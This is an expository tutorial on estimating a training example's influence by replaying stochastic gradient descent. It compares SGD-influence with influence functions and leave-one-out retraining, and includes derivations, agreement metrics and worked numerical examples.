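# Replaying stochastic gradient descent to estimate a training example's influence

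## Background: SGD, removing one example, and influence functions

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to individual training examples. One family of methods does this by retracing the training run. These methods start with the small change that leaving out an example would have made at the step that used it, then carry that change through every later step to the finished model. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) gave this approach its basic form and named the quantity it estimates SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network. The main older alternative, the influence function, needs only the finished model and the training data.

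Both address the practical question of which training examples contributed to a model's error. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, built a test case whose answer they already knew. They used the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict which of them a hospital would readmit within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang found the cause by estimating each training example's influence on one of the wrong predictions. Each of the four remaining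 children had 30 to 40 times the estimated influence of the next most influential patient.

### Training by stochastic gradient descent

A model has $p$ adjustable parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$, such as an image and its label. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss over the $N$ training examples small. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a short enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

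SGD takes thousands of such steps, each based on a small batch of examples (a mini-batch) instead of the whole training set. With $S_t$ for the batch at step $t$ and $|S_t|$ for the number of examples in it, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

The positive number $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. An epoch is one pass through the training set. In one experiment, Hara and colleagues trained an image classifier on 40,000 small photographs for 20 epochs, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.05. Training therefore took 625 updates per epoch, or 12,500 in all, and each photograph was used in 20 of them.

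Each SGD update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced. If an example shifts the parameters at step 100, SGD computes the gradients at slightly different parameters in step 101 and in every later step. The Hessian $H$, the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures the loss's curvature and so describes how much the gradients change in response.

The tool that puts the Hessian to use is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve by its tangent line: $f(x+d) \approx f(x) + f'(x)\,d$. For $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=2$, the tangent gives 9.2 as the value at 2.1, where the true value is 9.261. At $x=3$ it gives 20, and the true value is 27. The approximation is good for small moves and can be very bad for large ones. Applied to the gradient, it reads

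$$\nabla\ell(z;\theta+\delta) \approx \nabla\ell(z;\theta) + H\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small change in the parameters and $H$ is the Hessian of that example's loss. The influence function applies this approximation once, at the final model. The SGD-influence estimator applies it at every update after the one that used the example.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to find out what a training example contributed is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and comparing the two models. We can compare their parameters or a quantity that depends on the parameters, most often the loss on a test example. If the test loss is higher without the training example, then that example helped the model on the test example.

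Ranking all $N$ training examples this way takes $N$ extra training runs, which Hara and colleagues already considered demanding at $N \approx 100$. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of grammar learning, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 67 million parameters on a larger but still modest set of 2,442,181 sentences. A typical run took 23 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so leaving out each sentence in turn would take about 56 million processor-hours, or some 6,400 years on a single H100. They retrained 270 times, using about 5,700 processor-hours, but removed sentences in large groups, typically 60,000 at once.

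Cost aside, leave-one-out retraining is not fully specified until someone decides whether the second run keeps the first run's starting parameters and batch order.

### The influence function

Statisticians met this problem first in linear regression, where it has an exact solution. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked how far the fitted coefficients move when one data point is absent. With $n$ data points that seems to call for $n+1$ regressions, but an algebraic identity gets every answer from the one fit to the full data. Write $X$ for the matrix of all inputs, $x_i$ for the inputs of point $i$, and $R_i$ for its residual, meaning the observed value minus the fitted one. Deleting the point changes the coefficients by exactly

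$$-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i R_i}{1-v_i},$$

where $v_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for points with unusual inputs. Cook used this to build a distance measure and tried it on US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1951 moved the fit most, although 1956 had the largest residual once Cook had divided each residual by its standard error. An influential point and an outlier are not the same thing.

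Most models have no such identity. The influence function instead estimates the effect of removing an example by calculating the effect of an infinitesimal reduction in its weight and extrapolating to full removal. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics and its use in deep learning to Koh and Liang.

The derivation is short. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average training loss, and suppose $\hat\theta$ minimises it. Now reduce the weight of example $z_j$ by $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(z_j;\theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ removes the example completely. At the new minimum, $\hat\theta+\delta$, the gradient of the new objective must be zero:

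$$\nabla J(\hat\theta+\delta) - \varepsilon\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta+\delta) = 0.$$

Apply the Taylor approximation and drop the term in which $\varepsilon$ multiplies $\delta$, since both are small. That leaves $\nabla J(\hat\theta) + H\delta - \varepsilon\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta) \approx 0$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the average loss at $\hat\theta$. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum. Solving for $\delta$ with $\varepsilon = 1/N$ gives the influence function estimate of the parameter change:

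$$\hat\theta_{-j} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-j}$ denotes the parameters that minimise the loss without example $j$. Koh and Liang's basic formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example rather than removing the example.

The gradient in this formula is the direction in which the example's own loss increases. Removing the example lets the parameters move that way, because training no longer minimizes that loss. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves sharply.

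A one-parameter model with training data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$ illustrates the size of the error. The minimum is at the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is $4-10=-6$, so the formula predicts that removing this example changes $\theta$ by $-6/4=-1.5$. The actual change is $-2$, because the mean of the other three numbers is 2. The estimate is $(N-1)/N$ times the true change, which makes it 25% too small with four examples and 0.5% too small with 200. The estimate is also too small in linear regression, where the influence function gives Cook's exact expression without the division by $1-v_i$.

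To estimate the change in a test loss, one takes the dot product of that loss's gradient at the final parameters, called the query vector $u$, with the parameter change: $\frac1N u^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$. Inverting $H$ directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided the inversion by using Hessian-vector products. Multiplying one example's Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as one gradient and doesn't require forming the matrix. An iterative solver uses these products to find $H^{-1}u$ once, after which each training example requires only its gradient and a dot product. On a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predictions closely matched the results when Koh and Liang removed examples and retrained.

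### Why neural networks usually miss the requirements

The derivation assumes that the final parameters $\hat\theta$ minimize the training loss, which makes $\nabla J(\hat\theta)$ zero. It also assumes that $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the average loss curves upward in every direction away from $\hat\theta$. If the loss is flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse. If it curves downward in some direction, $H$ may still have an inverse, but the inverse reverses the sign of the predicted movement along that direction.

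The formula applies even when the loss has several minima, as long as the model is at a strict local minimum, and it predicts how that minimum shifts. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the common requirement that the loss be convex, or shaped like a single bowl, is therefore too strict.

Most neural networks don't satisfy even the weaker condition. Training rarely ends at a minimum of the training loss, because practitioners care about error on held-out data and stop when that error is lowest, a practice called early stopping. Large language models often see their data only once (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*), and there is no reason to expect the gradient to be zero after a single epoch.

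The other difficulty is curvature, because a network's loss is not convex. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) add in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that a network with more parameters than training examples has many global optima. Which one a run reaches depends on where it started and how the optimiser moved. The Hessian at that optimum may well be singular (without an inverse), and before convergence the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, which mean that the loss curves downward in some directions. Koh and Liang trained a small image network of 2,616 parameters for 500,000 iterations. It had not converged, since another 500,000 iterations lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12, and its Hessian was not positive definite.

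The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal and so raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their network, and Hara and colleagues used 1.0 for theirs when they ran the influence function as a baseline. Many later implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues for the common losses. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends combining the two because the resulting matrix is always invertible. However, this matrix is not the Hessian used in the derivation, and Sindlinger and colleagues count the resulting deviation from leave-one-out retraining among the theoretical reasons to doubt influence functions on language models.

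Broken assumptions alone don't show how wrong the estimates are in practice. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual loss changes for a network that had not converged, although they retrained from the already trained parameters and tested only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence. When an assumption fails, there is reason to check the estimates against real retraining, which requires a measure of agreement.

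### Measuring agreement with actual retraining

To check influence estimates, researchers typically rerun training to compute the true influence of each example in some set, then compare the results with the estimates for the same examples. Most papers compare rankings, since users mainly want to know which examples matter most.

Spearman correlation replaces each value in two lists with its rank in that list and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. It is 1 when both lists have the same order, near 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use it to score methods that retrace the training run.

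Kendall's tau, which Hara and colleagues chose, is the share of pairs of examples that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the lists agree on three pairs in four. Tau has the same range as Spearman correlation but a different scale, so a tau from one paper and a Spearman correlation from another are not directly comparable. For example, if an estimator ranks five examples correctly except for swapping the first two, Spearman correlation is 0.9, while tau is 0.8 because one pair in ten is in the wrong order.

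Someone cleaning a dataset will look only at the extremes, so the order in the middle of the list doesn't matter. The Jaccard index of top-ranked sets suits this use better. It divides the number of examples that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Hara and colleagues took the 20 examples with the ten largest positive and ten largest negative true influences, and compared them with the 20 chosen the same way from the estimates. If half of the estimated 20 are right, the index is only $10/30$, or 0.33.

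None of the three measures depends on scale. An estimator that doubled every influence would get a perfect score on each, so a high score supports the ranking but not the predicted size of any effect. Pearson correlation on the raw values is sensitive to the spacing between them, but a few extreme examples can dominate it. Bae and colleagues report both Pearson and Spearman correlations for influence functions on five networks trained on handwritten digits and retrained from scratch. For one of these networks, VGG13, the Pearson correlation was 0.45 and the Spearman correlation was −0.07. Across all five, the Spearman correlation stayed between −0.08 and 0.12, which is close to no agreement.

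In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed the inverse-Hessian product more accurately and reached higher Spearman correlations, around 0.5 in many settings. However, they tested predictions for models retrained on random subsets of the data, where the effects are larger and easier to detect than the effect of removing one example.

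## What is removed and what is held fixed

To define a run without one example, Hara and colleagues keep the original run's starting parameters, batch order and learning rates. Their counterfactual run, which they call counterfactual SGD, skips only the gradient of example $j$, wherever that example comes up:

$$\theta_{-j,1}=\theta_1,\qquad \theta_{-j,t+1}=\theta_{-j,t}-\eta_t\,g_{-j,t},\qquad\text{where}\quad g_{-j,t}=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t,\;i\neq j}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_{-j,t}).$$

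SGD-influence at step $t$ is the difference $\theta_{-j,t}-\theta_t$. It is zero until the run first uses the example. It is defined at every step, so training doesn't need to have converged.

The definition also fixes the number of steps, so the counterfactual run stops where the original did, even though early stopping might have ended training at a different step without the example. Any other randomness in training, such as random cropping of images, must also match. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) makes a comparison this strict on language models, using pairs of runs that are identical bit for bit up to step 200 of 9,536, differ at that step in one row of a 256-row batch, and are deterministic afterwards.

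Other counterfactuals keep less of the original run, or remove less from it.

| Counterfactual | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from every step | The example's gradient is missing throughout one recorded run | What did this example contribute to this model? |
| Removal from one step | The gradient is missing at one step of that run | What did this one use of the example contribute to this model? |
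| Retraining with a fresh seed | The example is gone, and the starting parameters and batch order are new | What could a new model trained without the example be like? |
| Shift in the distribution of models | The example is gone from many runs with different seeds | How does the example affect the range of models that training produces? |

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) notes that two methods can rank the same examples differently and both be exact if they use different counterfactuals. If they use the same counterfactual and still disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

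### The batch-size divisor

Counterfactual SGD drops the removed example's term from the sum but still divides by $|S_t|$, the original batch size. Each remaining gradient therefore keeps its original weight, and the update loses only the removed example's contribution.

Ordinary training code would usually do something else. If it averages over whatever the batch contains, the divisor drops by one and every remaining example counts for more. If it deletes the example from a shuffled list before cutting the list into batches, the first example of the next batch moves up to fill the gap, and so on through the rest of the epoch. Write $B$ for the batch size, $g_j$ for the removed example's gradient, $\bar g$ for the mean gradient of the others in its batch, and $g_r$ for the gradient of a replacement. Immediately after the step, the parameter difference is

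$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,g_j \;\text{ (fixed divisor)},\qquad \frac{\eta}{B}\,(g_j-\bar g)\;\text{ (reduced divisor)},\qquad \frac{\eta}{B}\,(g_j-g_r)\;\text{ (refilled batch)}.$$

With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, a batch of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a learning rate of 0.1, one SGD step from $\theta=0$ moves $\theta$ to 0.4. Without the 10, the step moves $\theta$ to 0.15 if the summed gradient is still divided by 4, and to 0.2 if it is divided by 3. If another 10 replaces the removed one, $\theta$ moves to 0.4 again, so the removal has no effect on this step.

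Keeping the divisor fixed compares the example with having nothing in its place, while the alternatives compare it with the other examples in its batch or with its substitute. Near a minimum, the other examples' gradients average out to about zero over many batches, so the choice of divisor matters little, but it can matter a lot early in training.

Published tests differ in how they treat the rest of the batch. *LoRIF* (2026) deletes the example from its original batch, which shrinks from 8 examples to 7, and leaves all later batches unchanged. If the code averages over the seven, each counts about 14% more. *Learned, Then Lost* keeps 256 rows in the batch, so the result depends on what the other run has in the altered row. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on temporal dependence, write the SGD update as a sum of gradients with no divisor, so removing an example removes its term and leaves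 the others unchanged. Hara and colleagues' fixed divisor has the same effect.

### One use or every use

Wang and colleagues also formalised removal from a single step, under the name trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Let $\theta'_T$ be the final parameters of a run that omits $z_j$ at step $s$ only and uses it as usual everywhere else. For a validation example $z_{\text{val}}$, the quantity is

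$$\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta'_T)-\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta_T).$$

A positive value means that this one use of the example lowered the validation loss.

Papers use the name "SGD-influence" for different quantities. Wang and colleagues credit the one-step idea to Hara and colleagues, who they say called it SGD-influence, but Hara and colleagues' definition removes the example from every step and gives a difference in parameters rather than in loss. Deng and colleagues use the name for a first-order approximation of the one-step quantity. If training passes through the data only once, removing an example from one step or from every step gives the same counterfactual run. Over 20 epochs, each example has one every-step influence and 20 one-step influences.

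Two copies of the same example can have different influence if the run sees them at different steps. With the same loss, one example per batch, a learning rate of 0.5 and a start at 0, each update moves $\theta$ halfway to the current example. If the run sees 4, then 1, then 4 again, $\theta$ goes to 2, then 1.5, then 2.75. Without the first 4, the run ends at 2.25, a change of −0.5. Without the last 4, it ends at 1.5, a change of −1.25. The influence function would give both copies the same score, as Wang and colleagues point out, because it depends only on the final model.

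The first 4 has the smaller effect partly because the second 4 remains in the run. Without the first, $\theta$ is further from 4 when the second is used, so the second update is larger. If the run had ended before the second 4, removing the first would have changed the result from 1.5 to 0.5, twice the change it makes in the full run. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern with an early document about quantum computing, which loses influence on the final language model if many similar documents follow it.

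The answer also depends on how the dataset is indexed. The sequence 4, 1, 4 could come from two identical examples, each used once, or from one example used twice. The updates in the original run are the same in both cases, but in the second, removing the example from every step takes out both 4s, and the run ends at 0.5, a change of −2.25. A small influence for one copy of a text is therefore weak evidence that training without the content would have produced a similar model. Testing that requires removing all the copies together.

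Hara and colleagues' data-cleansing experiment falls between the two definitions. After selecting harmful examples, they retrained with ordinary SGD for 19 epochs and switched to counterfactual SGD only in the 20th, so the "removed" examples were still used for most of training. An improvement in that test supports withholding the examples at the end of training, but it doesn't establish that the dataset is better without them. They report results for full counterfactual SGD separately.

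### When later data depend on the learner

Holding the batches fixed makes sense for a dataset collected and shuffled in advance, because the later batches would have been the same with or without the example. But in reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so if it had not learned from one result, it might have acted differently and collected different data.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals for a learner that collects its own data. Replay changes the weight of one observation and then trains the learner on the data it originally recorded. Recollection, as Rege calls it, keeps the record only up to that observation and lets the altered learner collect the rest again. If the later data do not depend on the learner, the recollection effect equals the replay effect averaged over the possible later data.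 Otherwise, the recollection effect also includes the change in which data the learner is likely to encounter.

Rege proves with a two-step example that no amount of replay can recover this component in general. The learner's state is 0 after the first update, or −1 if that update is left out. The second observation is 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta$ is the learner's state, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. The final state equals the second observation.

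In the normal run, the second observation is 1 with probability one half, whatever $\gamma$ is. Replay gives an influence of zero because the recorded second observation determines the final state on its own. Under recollection, the expected final state without the first update is $\sigma(-\gamma)$, which is 0.12 for $\gamma=2$ and 0.88 for $\gamma=-2$, compared with 0.5 in the normal run. The environments with $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=-2$ produce the same distribution of records and the same replay results for every possible record, so no calculation from records and replay results can distinguish them.

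Replay can even get the sign of an example's influence wrong. Rege's proof uses a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, and shifts its probabilities towards choices that are rewarded. The size of each update is inversely proportional to the probability of the option chosen. The learner starts with a 1/4 probability of choosing A. It chooses A and receives a reward, which raises that probability to 1/2. In the second round, A is always rewarded and B nearly always is.

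Suppose the first reward had counted for slightly more, so that the learner entered the second round with a probability of choosing A slightly above 1/2. If the second choice stays as recorded and is rewarded, a choice of A moves the learner less towards A than before, and a choice of B moves it further away. When the second learning rate is above 1, this change in step size outweighs the higher starting probability, and the final probability of A is lower. However, a learner that chooses again is more likely to pick A and be rewarded for it. With a second learning rate of 2 and a 99% chance that B is rewarded, Rege's formulas give a rate of change in the final probability of A of about −0.02 under replay and +0.25 under recollection.

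These settings are deliberately extreme. For the same kind of learner, Rege shows that the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small and neither option's probability gets close to zero. Recollection can also be computed from records if the learner affects later data only through the actions it chooses and the probabilities of those actions are known, because one can then reweight the recorded futures. *RL-IF* (2026) gives a first-order estimator for reinforcement learning that accounts for a removal's effects on both the parameter updates and the sampling of new data.

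The objection does not apply to ordinary training on a fixed, pre-shuffled dataset, but it can apply when batches are selected during training. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues select examples whose gradients at the current model align with those of a validation batch. Removing an example would change the model and could therefore change later selections. Replaying the recorded batches still gives a well-defined answer, but it omits any effect the example had by changing the selection.

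### From one run to the dataset

The same dataset can produce many different training runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes what an example did to a specific trained model from what would happen if someone trained a new model without it. SGD-influence addresses the first. The second concerns the training algorithm, and because the outcome of a new run is random, a method can at best predict it on average.

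A single retraining with a fresh seed is a poor way to answer either question, because both the seed and the removal change the model, and the seed's effect is usually much larger than that of removing one example among thousands. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, argues on these grounds that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken. Noise alone can cause a low correlation between estimates and single retrained models.

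For each seed, one can train with and without the example from the same starting point and with the same batches, then average the differences over seeds. This pairing estimates the same difference in means as unpaired runs would, usually with much less noise. *LoRIF* does this for 50 removed examples and 50 seeds, which takes 2,550 training runs of a small language model on only 1,024 text sequences. Each pair gives the example's effect in a single run, so SGD-influence can be averaged over seeds to approximate the across-run effect. The two differ somewhat because ordinary training on the smaller dataset would put another example in the removed one's place in the batch.

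The mean influence can still miss an example's effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 under one seed and 3 under another, and removing an example changes the first output by +1 and the second by −1. The average influence is zero, yet the two runs no longer differ, since both output 2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of trained models, for instance by the change in variance or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, one training point had the largest effect on the mean and another had the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the second point changed the mean only modestly but made the retrained models' outputs vary far more.

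An exact counterfactual run shows how much one model's final parameters would have changed if a given gradient had been left out, with the same initialization and batches. This is the right kind of evidence for explaining why a particular deployed model makes a particular error, but it is weak evidence for deleting the example before the next training run, when the example will appear at different steps and affect a different model. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data which seem unimportant in one run may matter in the next, so that deleting them causes an unexpected drop in performance. To support a claim about the dataset, the effect must recur across seeds.

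## How a removal is carried through later updates

Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of removing an example using only the original training run. The derivation below assumes a single epoch, so the run uses each example once. If an example appears several times, it contributes one term to the estimate for each appearance.

### The one-epoch estimator

Suppose the run uses example $j$ at step $s$, and write $d_t=\theta_{-j,t}-\theta_t$ for the SGD-influence at step $t$. Before update $s$ the two runs are identical, so $d_s=0$. In update $s$ they compute the same gradients at the same parameters, and the only difference is that the original run also subtracts example $j$'s term. Subtracting one update from the other cancels everything else and leaves

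$$d_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s).$$

From then on both runs use the same batches, but at different parameters. Subtracting the updates again gives, for every $t>s$,

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\Big[\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t+d_t)-\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\Big].$$

Both equations are exact. The trouble with the second is that it needs gradients at $\theta_t+d_t$, parameters that only the counterfactual run reaches. The Taylor approximation removes this obstacle by replacing each bracket with that example's Hessian times $d_t$. With $H_t$ for the average of those Hessians over the batch,

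$$d_{t+1}\approx d_t-\eta_tH_td_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,d_t.$$

The matrix $Z_t=I-\eta_tH_t$ is the propagation matrix of update $t$, and every number in it comes from the original run. Applying one such matrix for each update from $s+1$ to the last, $T-1$, gives the estimator:

$$\theta_{-j,T}-\theta_T\;\approx\;Z_{T-1}Z_{T-2}\cdots Z_{s+1}\,\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s).$$

The matrix nearest the gradient is applied first. $Z_s$ doesn't appear because the parameters with and without the example are still identical before update $s$. The gradient of an example used early in the run is multiplied by many matrices, while the gradient of an example in the last batch is multiplied by none, so two copies of the same example can get different estimates.

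The identity matrix in $Z_t$ keeps the existing difference, since each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. The term $-\eta_tH_t$ accounts for how that difference changes the later batch's gradient. In a direction where the batch loss has curvature $h$, the update multiplies the difference by $1-\eta_th$. At a learning rate of 0.05 and a steady curvature of 1, each update removes 5% of the difference, and less than 1% remains after 100 updates. At a steady curvature of −1, the difference grows by 5% per update and is about 130 times as large after 100.

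Wang and colleagues derive the same product differently. They weight the example's gradient at step $s$ by $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original run and $\varepsilon=1$ gives the run without that gradient, and they differentiate the final parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$, this derivative satisfies the recursion with $Z_t$ exactly. They approximate only when they use the derivative at $\varepsilon=0$ to estimate the whole change in the final parameters from $\varepsilon=0$ to $\varepsilon=1$.

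The estimator takes the true effect of a very slight down-weighting and extrapolates it to full removal. The influence function extrapolates in the same way, but it changes the example's weight in the training objective rather than in the updates. *MAGIC* calls the derivative through training the "exact influence function". "Exact" refers to the derivative, and the prediction for a deleted example may still be wrong.

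### What a positive score means

SGD subtracts gradients, so removing an example from an update adds its gradient back to the parameters, and the estimator starts with a plus sign. If the query vector $u$ is the gradient of a test loss, $u^\top(\theta_{-j,T}-\theta_T)$ is positive for a helpful example and negative for a harmful one.

Other papers reverse this sign convention. *MAGIC* differentiates with respect to an example's weight, which removal lowers, so its scores have the opposite sign. In *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), a study of small language models learning arithmetic, positive scores mark the harmful blocks of text. Wang and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They define ordinary leave-one-out influence as the original loss minus the retrained loss, and the trajectory-specific version as the retrained loss minus the original. Deleting every example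 with a negative score would therefore remove the harmful examples under Hara and colleagues' convention and the helpful ones under Lee and colleagues' convention.

### Three examples, worked forwards

A run with one parameter shows the recursion at work. The parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and each batch holds one example with loss $\tfrac12a(\theta-b)^2$. Such a loss has gradient $a(\theta-b)$ and Hessian $a$. The run uses three examples in this order:

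- A, with $a=1$ and $b=4$. The gradient at 0 is −4, so the parameter moves to 2.
- B, with $a=1$ and $b=0$. The gradient at 2 is 2, so the parameter moves to 1.
- C, with $a=0.5$ and $b=2$. The gradient at 1 is −0.5, so the parameter ends at 1.25.

With a single parameter, each propagation matrix is the number $1-0.5a$, which is 0.5 for B's update and 0.75 for C's. Leaving out A creates an initial difference of $0.5\times(-4)=-2$. B's update halves this to −1, and C's update then shrinks it to −0.75.

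| Example left out | Difference after A's update | After B's update | After C's update | End of an actual rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |

Subtracting 1.25 from the reruns' end points gives −0.75, +0.75 and −0.25, so all three estimates are exact. This is because the losses are quadratic, so their gradients are linear in $\theta$ and a first-order Taylor approximation of them has no error. In Hara and colleagues' error analysis, each step's error contains the difference between the Hessian on the original path and the Hessian somewhere between the two runs. That difference is zero if curvature doesn't depend on the parameters, even if curvature varies between examples, as it does here between B and C.

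Neural networks have no such guarantee, and a small change to the example shows how wrong the estimate can be. If B's loss is changed to $\theta^4/16$, its gradient at 2 is still 2, so the original run is unchanged, but its curvature there is 3 instead of 1. The factor for B's update becomes $1-0.5\times3=-0.5$, and the estimate for leaving out A becomes +0.75. In the rerun, the parameter is still at 0 when B comes up, B's gradient there is zero, and the run again ends at 0.5. The true change is still −0.75, so the estimate has the right size but the wrong sign.

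### One vector per example, or one per query

The table above tracks each removal forwards, which soon takes a lot of memory and computation. Each example needs its own difference vector, as long as the model's parameter vector, and each later update must multiply every vector collected so far by a matrix. One epoch over 40,000 images in batches of 64, the size of Hara and colleagues' image experiment, has 625 updates and requires 40,000 vectors and about 12.5 million matrix-vector multiplications.

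Usually, though, nobody wants the 40,000 vectors themselves. They want one number per example, such as the effect on the validation loss, and the estimate of that number is

$$u^\top Z_{T-1}Z_{T-2}\cdots Z_{s+1}\,\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s).$$

The result is the same whichever end the multiplication starts from. Starting at the right means carrying example $j$'s gradient forwards through training. Starting at the left means carrying the query vector backwards. Hessians are symmetric, so the backward recursion is simply

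$$u_{T-1}=u,\qquad u_{t-1}=Z_tu_t=u_t-\eta_tH_tu_t,$$

and the estimate for an example used at step $s$ is $\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,u_s^\top\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)$.

The vector $u_s$ measures how sensitive the final quantity is to a small change in the parameters just after update $s$, whatever caused the change. It doesn't depend on $j$, so the same vector works for all 64 images in a batch. One more multiplication produces the vector for the previous batch, so the whole epoch takes 624 multiplications instead of 12.5 million.

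Differentiating a loss backwards through SGD predates SGD-influence. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) used it to tune settings such as the learning rate. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues compared forward and backward differentiation in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (2017), and pointed out that the backward method has the same structure as backpropagation through time, a standard way to train recurrent networks. The backward method needs the whole history of parameters, but its running time doesn't grow in proportion to the number of settings, as the forward method's does.

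In one experiment that comes close to data attribution, Franceschi and colleagues corrupted the labels of 2,500 of 5,000 handwritten training digits, gave each digit its own weight, and adjusted the weights to lower the error on clean validation data. With 5,000 weights, they used the backward method, and the procedure could identify corrupted digits.

Forward tracking is still useful when the removal is chosen in advance, because one pass gives the effect of that removal on any number of queries, at every intermediate model. The removal can be a whole group of examples. Since the recursion is linear, a single vector can carry the group's combined effect, with a member's term added each time the run reaches that member. A backward pass gives the effect of every possible removal on one query at one model, so it is the method to use when searching a dataset for the examples that influenced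 that query.

### The algorithm

Hara and colleagues split the work into two phases. During training, the program saves the batch $S_t$, the learning rate $\eta_t$ and the parameters $\theta_t$ before each update. Saving every $\theta_t$ takes a great deal of storage for a large model. After training, the program goes through the record in reverse:

1. Set $u$ to the gradient of the quantity of interest at $\theta_T$, and set every example's score to zero.
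2. Load the record of the last update, $t=T-1$.
3. For each example $j$ in the batch, add $\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}u^\top\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)$ to its score.
4. Replace $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$.
5. Load the record of the update before and repeat steps 3 and 4, until none is left.

Scoring has to come before the change to $u$, because update $t$ does not act on a difference that it has itself only just created. In the three-example run, take the final parameter itself as the quantity of interest, so that $u$ starts at 1:

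| Update | Gradient | $u$ when scoring | Score ($u\times0.5\times$ gradient) | Factor then applied to $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A | −4 | 0.375 | −0.75 | none needed |

The scores match the forward calculation, and a single number, $u$, served all three examples.

### Multiplying by a Hessian without building it

At 10 million parameters a Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Like Koh and Liang's method, step 4 needs only a Hessian-vector product, which comes from an identity:

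$$Hu=\nabla_\theta\big(u^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\big)\quad\text{with } u \text{ held fixed}.$$

The dot product in brackets, $\sum_m u_m\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_m$, is a single number that depends on $\theta$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta_k$ is $\sum_m u_m\,\partial^2\ell/\partial\theta_k\partial\theta_m$, which is row $k$ of the Hessian times $u$.

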